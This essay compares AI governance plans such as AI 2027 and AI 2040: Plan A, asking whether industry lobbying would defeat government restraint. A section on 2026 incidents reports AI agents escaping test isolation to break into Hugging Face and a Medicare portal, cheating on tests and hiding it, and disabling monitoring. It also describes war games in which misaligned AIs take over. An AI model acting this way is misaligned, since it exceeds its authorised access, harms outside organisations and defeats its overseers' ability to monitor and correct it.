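It is also strange that investors in AI 2027 never press the government to avoid restraint. They invest heavily in AI start-ups in July 2027, and in the race ending their enormous profits make it easy to open more special economic zones for robot factories. When the committee slows down OpenBrain and the president closes five rival projects, AI 2027 mentions no fall in share prices, although the White House had been relying on the stock market to calm the public only three months earlier.

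The token payments are the least believable part of the deal for the same reason. A chief executive might gladly trade a data centre for a seat on the committee that controls superintelligence, but the shareholders would get no seat, and they could sue directors who sold the company's most valuable equipment for almost nothing. Pension funds and lenders would also object. The footnote explains why the companies' leaders don't go to court but doesn't mention the shareholders.

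### Where the better ending would fail first

The government is already weakly independent of industry in February 2027, when industry leaders talk the president out of nationalisation. That decision precedes both endings, so it doesn't by itself rule out the better one. The slowdown first depends on independent officials in October, when the committee votes. They have to resist a chief executive who offers a reasonable-sounding compromise, knows far more about the technology than they do and can point to a Chinese competitor two months behind. If two of the six who vote to slow down accept the compromise, the race continues.

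The November merger could fail even after the Oversight Committee votes to restrict Agent-4. The Defense Production Act no longer lets the government requisition property, so the government would need the companies' consent or a new law. A single company holding out for full price could delay the transfer of its computers for months. DeepCent is already catching up by then, so OpenBrain's executives would have a strong argument for bringing back Agent-4.

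## AI 2040: Plan A and its willing president

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replaces most of the luck in *AI 2027*'s hopeful ending with a president who makes the right decision in time. Kokotajlo defended the plan in a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

He summed it up in four principles. Governments gain time by banning intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up enormously. Companies publish how they train their models. Other companies and countries then catch up, so nobody controls the only powerful AI. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began, because otherwise a new race would start with far more computing power than the old one.

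### A decade under a moving ceiling

In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 presidential election. The winner proposes joint regulation to China in 2029 rather than let the companies race, slow them by a few months, sabotage Chinese projects or shut everything down. China agrees, partly because it is behind and would welcome a tie. AI development then stops for about six months while the two countries set up monitoring.

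Companies then resume training models under the shared limit on capability. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the limit at the level of top human experts, and researchers use huge numbers of expert-level AIs to work out how to control smarter ones. Superintelligence follows in 2040, though Kokotajlo says governments could keep waiting if nobody had worked out how to control it by then.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, most of which are in enormous data centres. Companies could easily afford the monitoring equipment. Kokotajlo expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment to add at most about 1 percent to the price of a new data centre.

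Companies would have a better reason to object to where new data centres are built. The United States might build its own in Mongolia and China might build in Canada, so that each could seize the other's data centres without attacking its territory. Chips could also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. In either case, American companies and their lenders would be paying for equipment that they could lose in a dispute over Taiwan.

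Each government would regulate its own companies, with no common regulator. In one passage of the scenario, American regulators want to ban a new training method that Chinese regulators consider safe. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes this passage and objects that the "deal" is only a transparency mechanism. But transparency would give some protection against regulatory capture. If an American company won over its regulator, China could see the result and complain, although the American president would still have to side with China against the company.

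### Whether the companies count as America

Alexander assumes that America acts wisely and foreigners act realistically, which leaves unclear which assumption applies to American AI companies. They would publish their research because it is good for the world if they share America's wisdom, but would fight the plan much as they fought SB 1047 if they are as realistic as the foreigners.

Kokotajlo gives a more useful rule. He says readers should by default treat everything in the scenario except the main recommendations as a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. By that rule, the companies behave realistically and only the government is unusually wise. His other comments support this reading. He says companies are "probably not going to like" publishing their research, thinks it unrealistic to expect them to do so voluntarily, and expects them to look for loopholes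 in any regulation.

The companies are therefore realistic opponents, but Plan A assumes that the president will overrule them. Its assumption of government independence is strongest in 2029, when the president has to choose the deal despite the industry's objections.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, told him that powerful companies often stop governments from adopting good ideas. She asked how likely it was that American AI companies wouldn't block the plan's transparency and wide sharing of the technology. He replied that the writers put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at roughly 5 to 20 percent. That is a little higher than their published range, so he may have been remembering loosely or including similar plans. The estimate doesn't answer her question, because China could also refuse the deal, and it is unclear how much of the remaining 80 to 95 percent he attributes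 to the companies.

"AI 2040: Plan A" relies on pressure from voters to overcome industry opposition. In its scenario, job losses and other disruption have made AI so prominent by 2028 that both presidential candidates offer increasingly dramatic ideas. The AI Futures Project's own war games give some reason to doubt that public pressure would be enough. In about 100 games, players have acted as presidents, companies and AIs. Most games start a few months before AI research becomes fully automatic, and in these the public is very angry "but usually doesn't accomplish much". Voters might do better if they had several years and an election. About ten games have tested Plan A, but they begin after the United States and China have informally agreed to it, so they can't show whether companies would have prevented the agreement.

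Even a president who wanted the deal would need other people's consent. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and states influence energy and construction. He argues that the plan gives the United States a Chinese-style command over industry that it doesn't have. Companies could also block the plan through Congress, the courts or the states.

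Kokotajlo responds to doubts about feasibility by arguing that what is politically possible can change very quickly. He says the Trump administration had regarded licensing as "the devil" and then ordered a halt to a deployment of Claude over fears that users could bypass its safeguards. The order shows that officials can overrule a frontier developer, but stopping one product is much easier than restraining every developer for 11 years, through the elections of 2032 and 2036. Friedman reports that the plan's own analysis gives the deal about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

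### What companies would keep

Plan A would cost the companies much less than MIRI's agreement. They could keep selling their existing models and training better ones. They would publish their methods but not their models' weights, so customers would still have to pay for access. The data centres serving customers would stay private. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau expects secret training methods to matter less and reliability and distribution to matter more, which should suit companies that already have hundreds of millions of users.

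The plan's scenario also has GDP growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032 or 2033. Governments then limit growth to one doubling a year by auctioning permits for new computing power and robots. AI computing capacity now doubles every seven months, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by 80,000 Hours, so chip makers would have a slower-growing but still excellent market.

The permits pay for a citizens' dividend, which becomes essential when only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs. In Alexander's account, the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Voters living on this money would probably resist a company that wanted free permits. But the dividend rises with computing power, so they might also press for more permits than is safe. Either way, the dividend begins four years after the president needs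 their support.

Developers that have fallen behind would gain the most, because they could read the leader's methods. Unlike the trailing companies in *AI 2027*, they would have good reason to support restraint from the start. Some employees of the leading companies may support parts of the plan too. Mowshowitz quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who doesn't agree with everything in it but loves its push for transparency and wider access.

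Fear could also make companies more cooperative. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why politicians competing for angry voters wouldn't take over the AI companies. A chief executive who expected a takeover or a complete shutdown might well lobby for Plan A as the mildest option.

### Why the leaders would still fight it

The leading developers have much less to gain. Kokotajlo says the United States would keep its lead in computing power but give up its lead in algorithms, which he considers a real concession to China. The companies that discovered the algorithms would be making a concession too. By his account, AI is a commodity by 2036, with many equivalent products competing for customers. The economy could double every year while the developers' profit margins shrank. The promised growth is therefore a weak inducement for investors who value OpenAI and Anthropic so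 highly because they expect those companies to stay ahead.

Those investors might also go to court. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets are property. The government could owe compensation for revealing secrets it had promised to keep, but not for revealing data that a company had submitted knowing it might be disclosed. Congress could therefore make publication a condition of future training, but forcing companies to reveal what they already know might be expensive.

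Share prices would probably fall as soon as the president announced the six-month pause. On a page that reproduces the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one commenter counts the crash and the resulting "industry outcry" among the main political barriers. He guesses the crash would be 30 to 50 percent as large as if governments dismantled the whole chip supply chain, because investors couldn't be sure the pause would end. Another commenter replies that investors should also expect progress to resume, and that Plan A offers a great deal of growth before 2040. That may be right about the market as a whole, but officials would have to get through the first few weeks before anyone saw the growth.

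Kokotajlo acknowledges that a chief executive who hopes to control superintelligence personally might be tempted to race for it, and he calls this the hardest case. He replies that even such a person could lose the struggle for control and would do better with a deal that gives everyone most of what they want. This argument might persuade a cautious executive, but people who run frontier developers tend to be confident of winning.

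### Lenient regulators and powerful presidents

Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their research partly because he distrusts auditors. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He would be very happy with strong independent audits as a fallback, but worries that companies or governments could corrupt the auditors, who couldn't discuss what they saw with outsiders. If the research were public, academics, nonprofits and rival companies could check a regulator's decisions, and the rivals would have a commercial reason to do so. This makes publication a serious countermeasure to the companies' control of expertise.

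Kokotajlo considers research transparency the part of the plan least likely to happen. If companies had it removed, the plan could turn out badly. In a recent war game, governments restricted computing power without requiring research transparency, and researchers made little progress on safety for several years. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something similar has happened about twice in war games. According to Mowshowitz, co-author Ryan Greenblatt is more optimistic that a partial version of the plan would help, but the core he wants to keep includes very strong transparency.

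Publication wouldn't remove the need for strict regulators. Romeo Dean, another co-author, has accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress must come from regulation, because researchers like to publish and might even work harder if their discoveries were public. Kokotajlo thinks that once governments have adopted Plan A, it is most likely to fail because regulators wrongly approve a dangerous AI, probably in the early years. He describes this as a mistake, but a regulator who hoped to work for the company could make the same decision.

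The commenter who predicted the crash also imagines how leniency might spread. An Indian company publishes a vague account of a new technique, and its easygoing regulator approves. American officials have only 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, so by the time they begin talks with India, two American companies have probably copied the technique. Nothing terrible has happened, so no president wants a diplomatic fight over it. The scenario shows a real weakness in letting countries correct each other by bargaining, because presidents can threaten each other over a few big decisions but not over the hundreds of small ones that companies can win.

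Other critics fear that Plan A would make governments too powerful. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says its controls violate the spirit of constitutional protections for speech and privacy and are "a recipe for authoritarianism", despite its writers' good intentions. Rodriguez asked whether a president who wanted to be a dictator could abuse the authority to decide which algorithms are safe and how much computing power each user is allowed.

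Kokotajlo disagreed that this was a big downside of the plan, arguing that a race is far more likely to leave one person in command of an unmatched army of AIs. Under Plan A, several companies in several countries would stay roughly level, and the public could see what values developers were training into their models. He had already conceded that these measures aren't enough, and in one war game the American president became a dictator anyway and divided the world with Xi. He suggested letting the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversee the president's decisions about AI.

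His comparison with an unregulated race is persuasive, but a president could redirect Plan A without becoming a dictator, just by approving a friendly company's models quickly and delaying a critic's. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials may hold a grudge. Publication would help, since a company that officials had turned down could point to a rival they had allowed to use the same methods.

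Kokotajlo also considers how companies might influence elections through their products. Publishing training methods would make it much easier to discover if OpenAI had secretly trained ChatGPT to favour certain candidates. The United States and China could also agree that their models must refuse to help with political advertising, though a super PAC could still hire people to make the advertisements. In the scenario's mid-2030s, voters press politicians to take reliable lie-detector tests about their past actions and plans. These tests could expose secret promises to donors, but they don't yet exist in 2029, when the president has to resist the companies.

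### The fight at home comes first

By late July 2026, Kokotajlo wished the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies before approaching China. He was partly responding to the researcher Richard Ngo, who, as Kokotajlo understood him, thought the plan conceded too much to the idea that America can't regulate AI until its rivals do. Kokotajlo now thinks China would take talks more seriously if Washington had already imposed costs on its own industry. Timing is another consideration, because his median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, before the deal in the scenario begins.

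*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. This gives politicians an answer to the industry's favourite argument, that restraint would help China, though that answer would be less convincing if Chinese researchers made more of the important discoveries themselves.

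One of Kokotajlo's tentative ideas is to make frontier developers use 80 percent of their computing budget to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps half for research. If a company does use half, the rule would cut its computing for research by 60 percent and increase its computing for customers by 60 percent. He expects the rule to slow AI progress by 25 to 50 percent and lower prices a little. He says some researchers at the companies are interested in such a limit.

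This is a clever rule because it restrains research without reducing what companies can sell. But it limits only the share of computing power used for research, not the total amount. A company whose computing power doubled every seven months would regain its original amount of research computing in just over nine months. Companies could also weaken the rule by arguing over who counts as a customer, much as OpenBrain chose a convenient definition of deployment. For example, a developer might sell access to a subsidiary that does research.

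The government may also lack the legal power to impose such a rule. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog points out that no existing statute explicitly covers the allocation of computing power or limits on AI capability. The president could try to stretch the Defense Production Act or the law on economic emergencies, but the Supreme Court has ruled 6 to 3 that the emergency law doesn't authorise peacetime tariffs. A new statute would be safer, but it would have to pass a Congress that the companies lobby. In *What’s the plan for Plan A legislation*, a supporter asks whether there is a bill he could urge his representatives to back.

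Starting at home also changes which president has to be willing. The scenario's wise president takes office in 2029, but Kokotajlo says a limit on research computing could begin more or less immediately, under Trump. The plan could then fail at the first step if Congress never passes the bill or Trump vetoes it. His successor could still offer China the original deal, but Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI systems would already be doing the companies' research by then.

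## Do crises free governments from industry influence?

Plan A expects voters' anger to let a president override the companies' objections. Other planners rely on something similar. Aschenbrenner expects a shock like Covid, MIRI lists a crisis among the things that could suddenly create political will, and Aguirre hopes for a widespread realisation of what AI developers are doing. The best reply to the complaint that the plans neglect lobbying is that public anger and security fears will outweigh it once the danger is plain.

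The reply fits Stigler's theory quite well, because a disaster gives voters a reason to study a policy they would normally ignore. By June 1962, American drug companies and their allies in the Senate had gutted a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver to regulate medicines more strictly. In July, newspapers reported how narrowly the country had avoided approving thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. In October, President Kennedy signed a law that made companies prove their medicines worked. Congress still left out Kefauver's plan to lower prices by weakening drug patents, an issue unrelated to the scandal.

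Some disasters change much less. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook school in Connecticut. Four months later 54 senators voted for wider background checks on gun buyers, but the bill needed 60 votes.

### From an incident to an enforced law

For a crisis to produce state restraint, five things have to happen in order, and companies can intervene at each step:

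1. Something goes wrong, and people outside the company find out. The company usually knows first and can delay or narrow what it discloses.
2. The public pays attention for long enough to worry politicians. Companies can present the incident as a technical fault they have already fixed, or stay away from hearings.
3. Officials come to believe that the danger is serious and that they must act. Companies supply much of the expertise, and can argue that restraint would help China.
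4. A legislature passes a law that binds developers. Companies can block it, weaken its text or offer voluntary pledges in its place.
5. Someone enforces the law after the public has moved on. Companies can go to court, hire the officials or wait for friendlier ones.

Even if each step had an 80 percent chance of following the one before, an incident would lead to an enforced law only about a third of the time.

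In an acute emergency, a government could skip some of these steps. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and about 15 advisers made the main decisions in 13 days, without waiting for Congress. A similar AI emergency would shut out most lobbyists. But the president would need advice from people who understood the models, and most of those people work for frontier developers.

### The incidents of 2026

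In July 2026 OpenAI launched about 10,000 AI agents, programs that use a model and other software to carry out tasks with little human direction, in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and roughly 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) takes these figures from Senate testimony by Chris Painter, the president of METR. Painter said the agents had also found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide the cheating.

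The damage was small. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

A month earlier, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI says it learned of this only in August and found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. OpenAI told the statistics service by email on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach.

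More disclosures followed. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had reported a testing incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable its monitoring.

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and could hardly have kept it secret because the victim was another company. It had much more discretion over disclosing the Medicare breach. According to White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Australian lawmakers that staff had seen a technical problem and contacted their technical counterparts. That may be true, but reporting it this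 way also kept the breach from ministers during the summer.

In its later lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If so, the public heard about a third of them at most, and public disclosure is unreliable even when a company is apologising and publishing reports.

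### Hearings and pledges in Washington

Some members of Congress reacted within days. By 23 July they had unveiled a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

The Senate became much more active in September. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do, and asked for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for assessing AI systems. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate safety bill with John Thune, the Republican leader. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people close to those talks said the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's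 resignation, which apparently influenced these senators more than the 700 agents had.

The negotiators considered a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz said the parties still had no agreement and that he was frustrated.

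On the same day, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company. They agreed that developers should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

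On 3 December the companies added dates, agreeing to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, whereas the June federal draft would have required auditors to get a licence from CAISI.

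Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed these dates. One of his vice chairs is Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders helped finance Leading the Future. Kupor's role is an example of influence through personnel at the point where public alarm should matter most, though his old job doesn't prove that he favours the industry.

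The pledges are still useful. A missed date will embarrass a company, and no legislature could have got auditors into six companies by New Year. But it is not illegal for a company to break its pledge.

### Lawsuits

Courts can act without waiting for Congress. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an injunction to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

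California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled the public about its safety practices and that its careless testing is a public nuisance. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He is using the state's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance, so no legislator had to withstand AI lobbying before he could file.

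He asks for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts can count many more violations than that. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic mesh implants, because it counted misleading communications separately.

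Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. Such an order could bind OpenAI's development of new models, which the White House accord can't do. But the case may take years, the order would cover only one company, and OpenAI could settle for less.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley suggested a simpler rule, "if you break it, you pay for it," which is close to Aguirre's strict liability. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged senators to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Hugging Face would probably have received nothing under Ohm's version.

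### Binding limits

Australia has gone further than Congress towards a binding law. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. He promised mandatory incident reporting and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The regulator would oversee security controls both during model development and after release, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The review also suggested making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

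The recommendation on reporting is softer than the announcement. It says only that the government should "consider" a mandatory system, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027, which gives companies months to argue about definitions and penalties. It has kept the review itself secret, which Albanese suggested was for national security. The secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the bill falls short of what the reviewers wanted.

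Australia is a useful comparison because it has no frontier developer to protect. Its government had already refused to give OpenAI and Anthropic a copyright exemption for training. Refusing is easier for a country whose growth doesn't depend on those companies, but such a country also has less power over them. Australian officials can fine OpenAI for what its agents do in Australia but can't stop a training run in Texas.

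The incidents seem to have changed what members of Congress are willing to propose. The June draft would have overridden state laws and, as released, left companies free to ignore their auditors. By 4 December there were three much stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

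The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources that go into them, which makes it the first serious American bill to include state restraint in the full sense.

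The evidence supports the view that crises help free governments from industry influence. California and New York dropped the power to stop a release when they revised their bills, and three federal proposals now include it. However, Democrats had also just won control of Congress, which may partly explain why the federal proposals go further.

None of the three has passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it was signed, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Trump signed it in mid-2027, the delayed measures would take effect at the end of 2028, around Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research. Such a delay is an easy way to weaken a law, even if its sponsors chose it for practical reasons.

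### What the companies asked for

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face attack by promising changes to its own practices, such as more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. By September some company leaders were publicly asking for regulation. Later that month six companies accepted the White House accord, which says only that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

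After the Medicare breach, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. At the same hearing, Anthropic's envoy argued that copyright agreements for all training material were "technically impossible". The companies were ready to accept an inexpensive reporting duty but kept fighting over copyright, which could cost them far more.

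When California sued, OpenAI complained that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major lab has found, and said it wanted to "advance strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". Industry-wide rules would be fairer and probably safer than rules for OpenAI alone, but they would take longer to write than a court order against one company.

Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said that many AI companies are urging more regulation but "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". A company can look responsible by asking for a new law while neglecting those that already apply to it.

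OpenAI has since gone further, with Altman publicly praising his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. In June, OpenAI's blueprint had opposed giving the government power to block a model. If the company has changed its mind, it could show this by supporting the SAFE AI Act with that power intact.

### Employees who want to stop

The companies are also arguing with their own staff. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November. They said many employees no longer believed their company's strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, but others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would choose profits over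 safety.

OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Frontier developers are therefore not single-minded opponents of restraint. But two dozen anonymous sources can't show what share of several thousand employees agree with them, and researchers don't decide what their company's lobbyists ask for.

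Dissenting employees have influence mainly through what they know. Companies can usually tell officials that nobody outside understands the technology, but an employee who resigns publicly does understand it. The September Senate talks suggest that politicians listen to these employees. If dissenters keep talking, they weaken the companies' control over both disclosure and expert advice.

One option being discussed inside the companies is to keep the best models for internal use only. This might protect the public from misuse, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models. Fewer outsiders would see such models misbehave. A law that covered only releases, as licensing under the MONITOR Act would, might not apply to them.

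### Party politics, China and the economy

Factors other than lobbying could also explain why Congress passed nothing in the autumn. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Cruz and Klobuchar couldn't agree on a text. The House left for six weeks before the election, after Speaker Mike Johnson warned Congress not to "smother American innovation". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the inaction to a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation. Even the bipartisan SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor so far.

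Some senators also had a real fear of China. At the September hearing, the Republican Joni Ernst said that if America paused, China wouldn't. Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which censors the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents run loose. AI companies make the same argument as Ernst and Peters, but senators may raise it without prompting from lobbyists.

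Trump explained his position in a post on 14 September, writing that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In the same post, he wondered when industry leaders had ever before asked for regulation that could bankrupt them. He was refusing rules that company leaders say they want, so he wasn't simply doing what they told him.

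But Trump went on to call AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history, and complained that Google wanted to build a huge plant in Finland because American permits were too difficult to get. This is structural power almost exactly as Lindblom described it, because the president worried about losing Google's investment without Google having to lobby against a safety bill.

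Ordinary lobbying probably also played some part. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) cites a Senate aide and a lobbyist on the proposed duty of care, so at least one lobbyist knew the terms before the public did. That proves access but not influence. Cruz didn't blame companies for the standstill, though a senator would rarely volunteer that companies had changed his mind.

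### What a few months can settle

The bills of early December came less than five months after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, with an election in between. In 1962 Congress passed a law less than three months after the thalidomide story, but Kefauver had been working on his bill for years. The comparison suggests that a law is much more likely to follow a crisis if legislators already have a draft, which is a good reason to write treaties and licensing bills early.

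The incidents of 2026 are a weak test of how people would respond to an obvious danger, because nobody died and Albanese himself called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. A more destructive attack might overwhelm the companies' resistance, as Aschenbrenner expects, but it might equally lead to a government project that gives the companies money and chips. Solender's examples of what Congress passed after the shocks of 2020 and 2021 include a gun safety law, but also $280 billion for semiconductors and research.

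Public alarm, resignations and sympathetic senators in both parties were not enough to produce a binding federal limit by early December, even while some company leaders were asking for regulation. This rules out the simplest version of the reply. It won't be clear before 2027 whether lobbying can weaken the new bills. Lobbying reports for the last quarter of 2026 are due in January and should list the bills each company worked on, but companies don't have to state which side they took. A better sign of lobbying's effect will be whether the SAFE AI Act keeps CAISI's power to limit how fast models improve.

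## How the plans compare when the government is not independent

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act but first removed CAISI's power to limit how fast models improve, the ControlAI and Aguirre plans would still lack a regulator that can stop a company. Aschenbrenner's forecast would hardly change, because it relies on officials bargaining with companies. The six texts depend on different people acting at different times, so the same industry pressure would weaken different parts of them.

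| Text | Treatment of industry opposition | Countermeasure | Who must be independent, and when | First step to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Explicit in ControlAI's later campaign, which expects more lobbying | Briefing lawmakers; developers must prove safety before training | Ministers and legislators when a bill is due, then a regulator for 20 years | The government never introduces the bill |
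| *Keep the Future Human* | Explicit: companies fight "tooth-and-nail" | Lawsuits by victims; public alarm | The president at the opening request, then whoever updates the cap | Companies talk the president out of the request |
| MIRI's treaty | Absent from the treaty, explicit in a 2026 paper | Rival inspectors; both governments must agree to changes | The president and Congress at adoption, then both governments for decades | The president never proposes talks |
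| *Situational Awareness* | Absent from the chapter on the government project | A role for Congress, including confirmation of key officials | Officials who negotiate the merger and then run the project | The contract leaves company executives in control |
| *AI 2027* | Explicit, as part of the story | None proposed, since it is a forecast; rival executives get seats in the better ending | Officials on the Oversight Committee in October 2027 | Two committee members accept the chief executive's compromise |
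| *Plan A* | Acknowledged: companies will dislike it and look for loopholes | Angry voters; published research | The president in 2029, then regulators in the early years | The president declines to propose the deal |

MIRI's treaty doesn't mention lobbying, but a later paper by one of its writers does. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists the influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett expects companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation, and perhaps to use their own models for propaganda. He cites one company that apparently paid for an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

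Barnett's remedies are less political than his diagnosis. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring devices, follow what AI systems can do, and talk to China. Mandatory reporting and inspectors stationed at the companies would make officials less dependent on what executives choose to tell them. But none of these measures would limit election spending or restrict which jobs officials can take next.

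### Where the political fight falls

MIRI's treaty and *Plan A* both start after somebody has won the main political fight, so they can include demanding measures. Friedman objects that a scenario can't properly test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He is right that such a plan is no evidence that it is feasible. But a finished text is still useful, because legislators may have only a few months to act in a crisis.

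A plan's expected effects also influence opposition to it before it is adopted. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the plan's policies, above all the publication of research, would "dramatically cut AI company profits". This was a reply to a critic who thought the plan's defenders had ignored the cost, but an investor could read it as a reason to start spending money to oppose the plan years before 2029.

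ControlAI and Aguirre include the political fight in their plans. ControlAI has staff who try to win over legislators, and Aguirre has a liability bill that could pass before a licensing agency exists. Both have made concessions to get started. ControlAI's British statement names no threshold, and Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. In return, they find out sooner whether they are losing. If a minister refuses to introduce a bill in 2027, ControlAI has time to try something else, while supporters of *Plan A* might not learn until 2029 that their president was unwilling.

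In *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, officials and companies settle their dispute over state restraint by bargaining. The companies get public money, protection from spies or seats on a committee, and the government gets a project it can claim as its own. This kind of plan seems the easiest to start, but it restrains the leading company least.

The six texts suggest that a plan is easier to adopt the more it offers companies and the less it restrains them. This trade-off isn't exact, since Kokotajlo's idea of reserving 80 percent of computing power for customers would cut research while giving companies more to sell. His wish to regulate American companies before approaching China would also make much of the fight over *Plan A* part of the plan itself, so supporters could begin that fight now.

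### Five approvals and one lobby

Suppose a plan needs approval from the president, the House, the Senate, a court and a regulator. If each has a 0.8 chance of agreeing, and none of the decisions affects the others, the chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. Now suppose the industry concentrates on the Senate and cuts its chance of agreeing to 0.2. The chance that all five agree falls to 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 0.08.

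A company that wants to block a plan can therefore ignore four of the five institutions, and it may not need much time. Many people in Washington thought Trump's executive order on AI testing was settled before he backed away from it in May 2026, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

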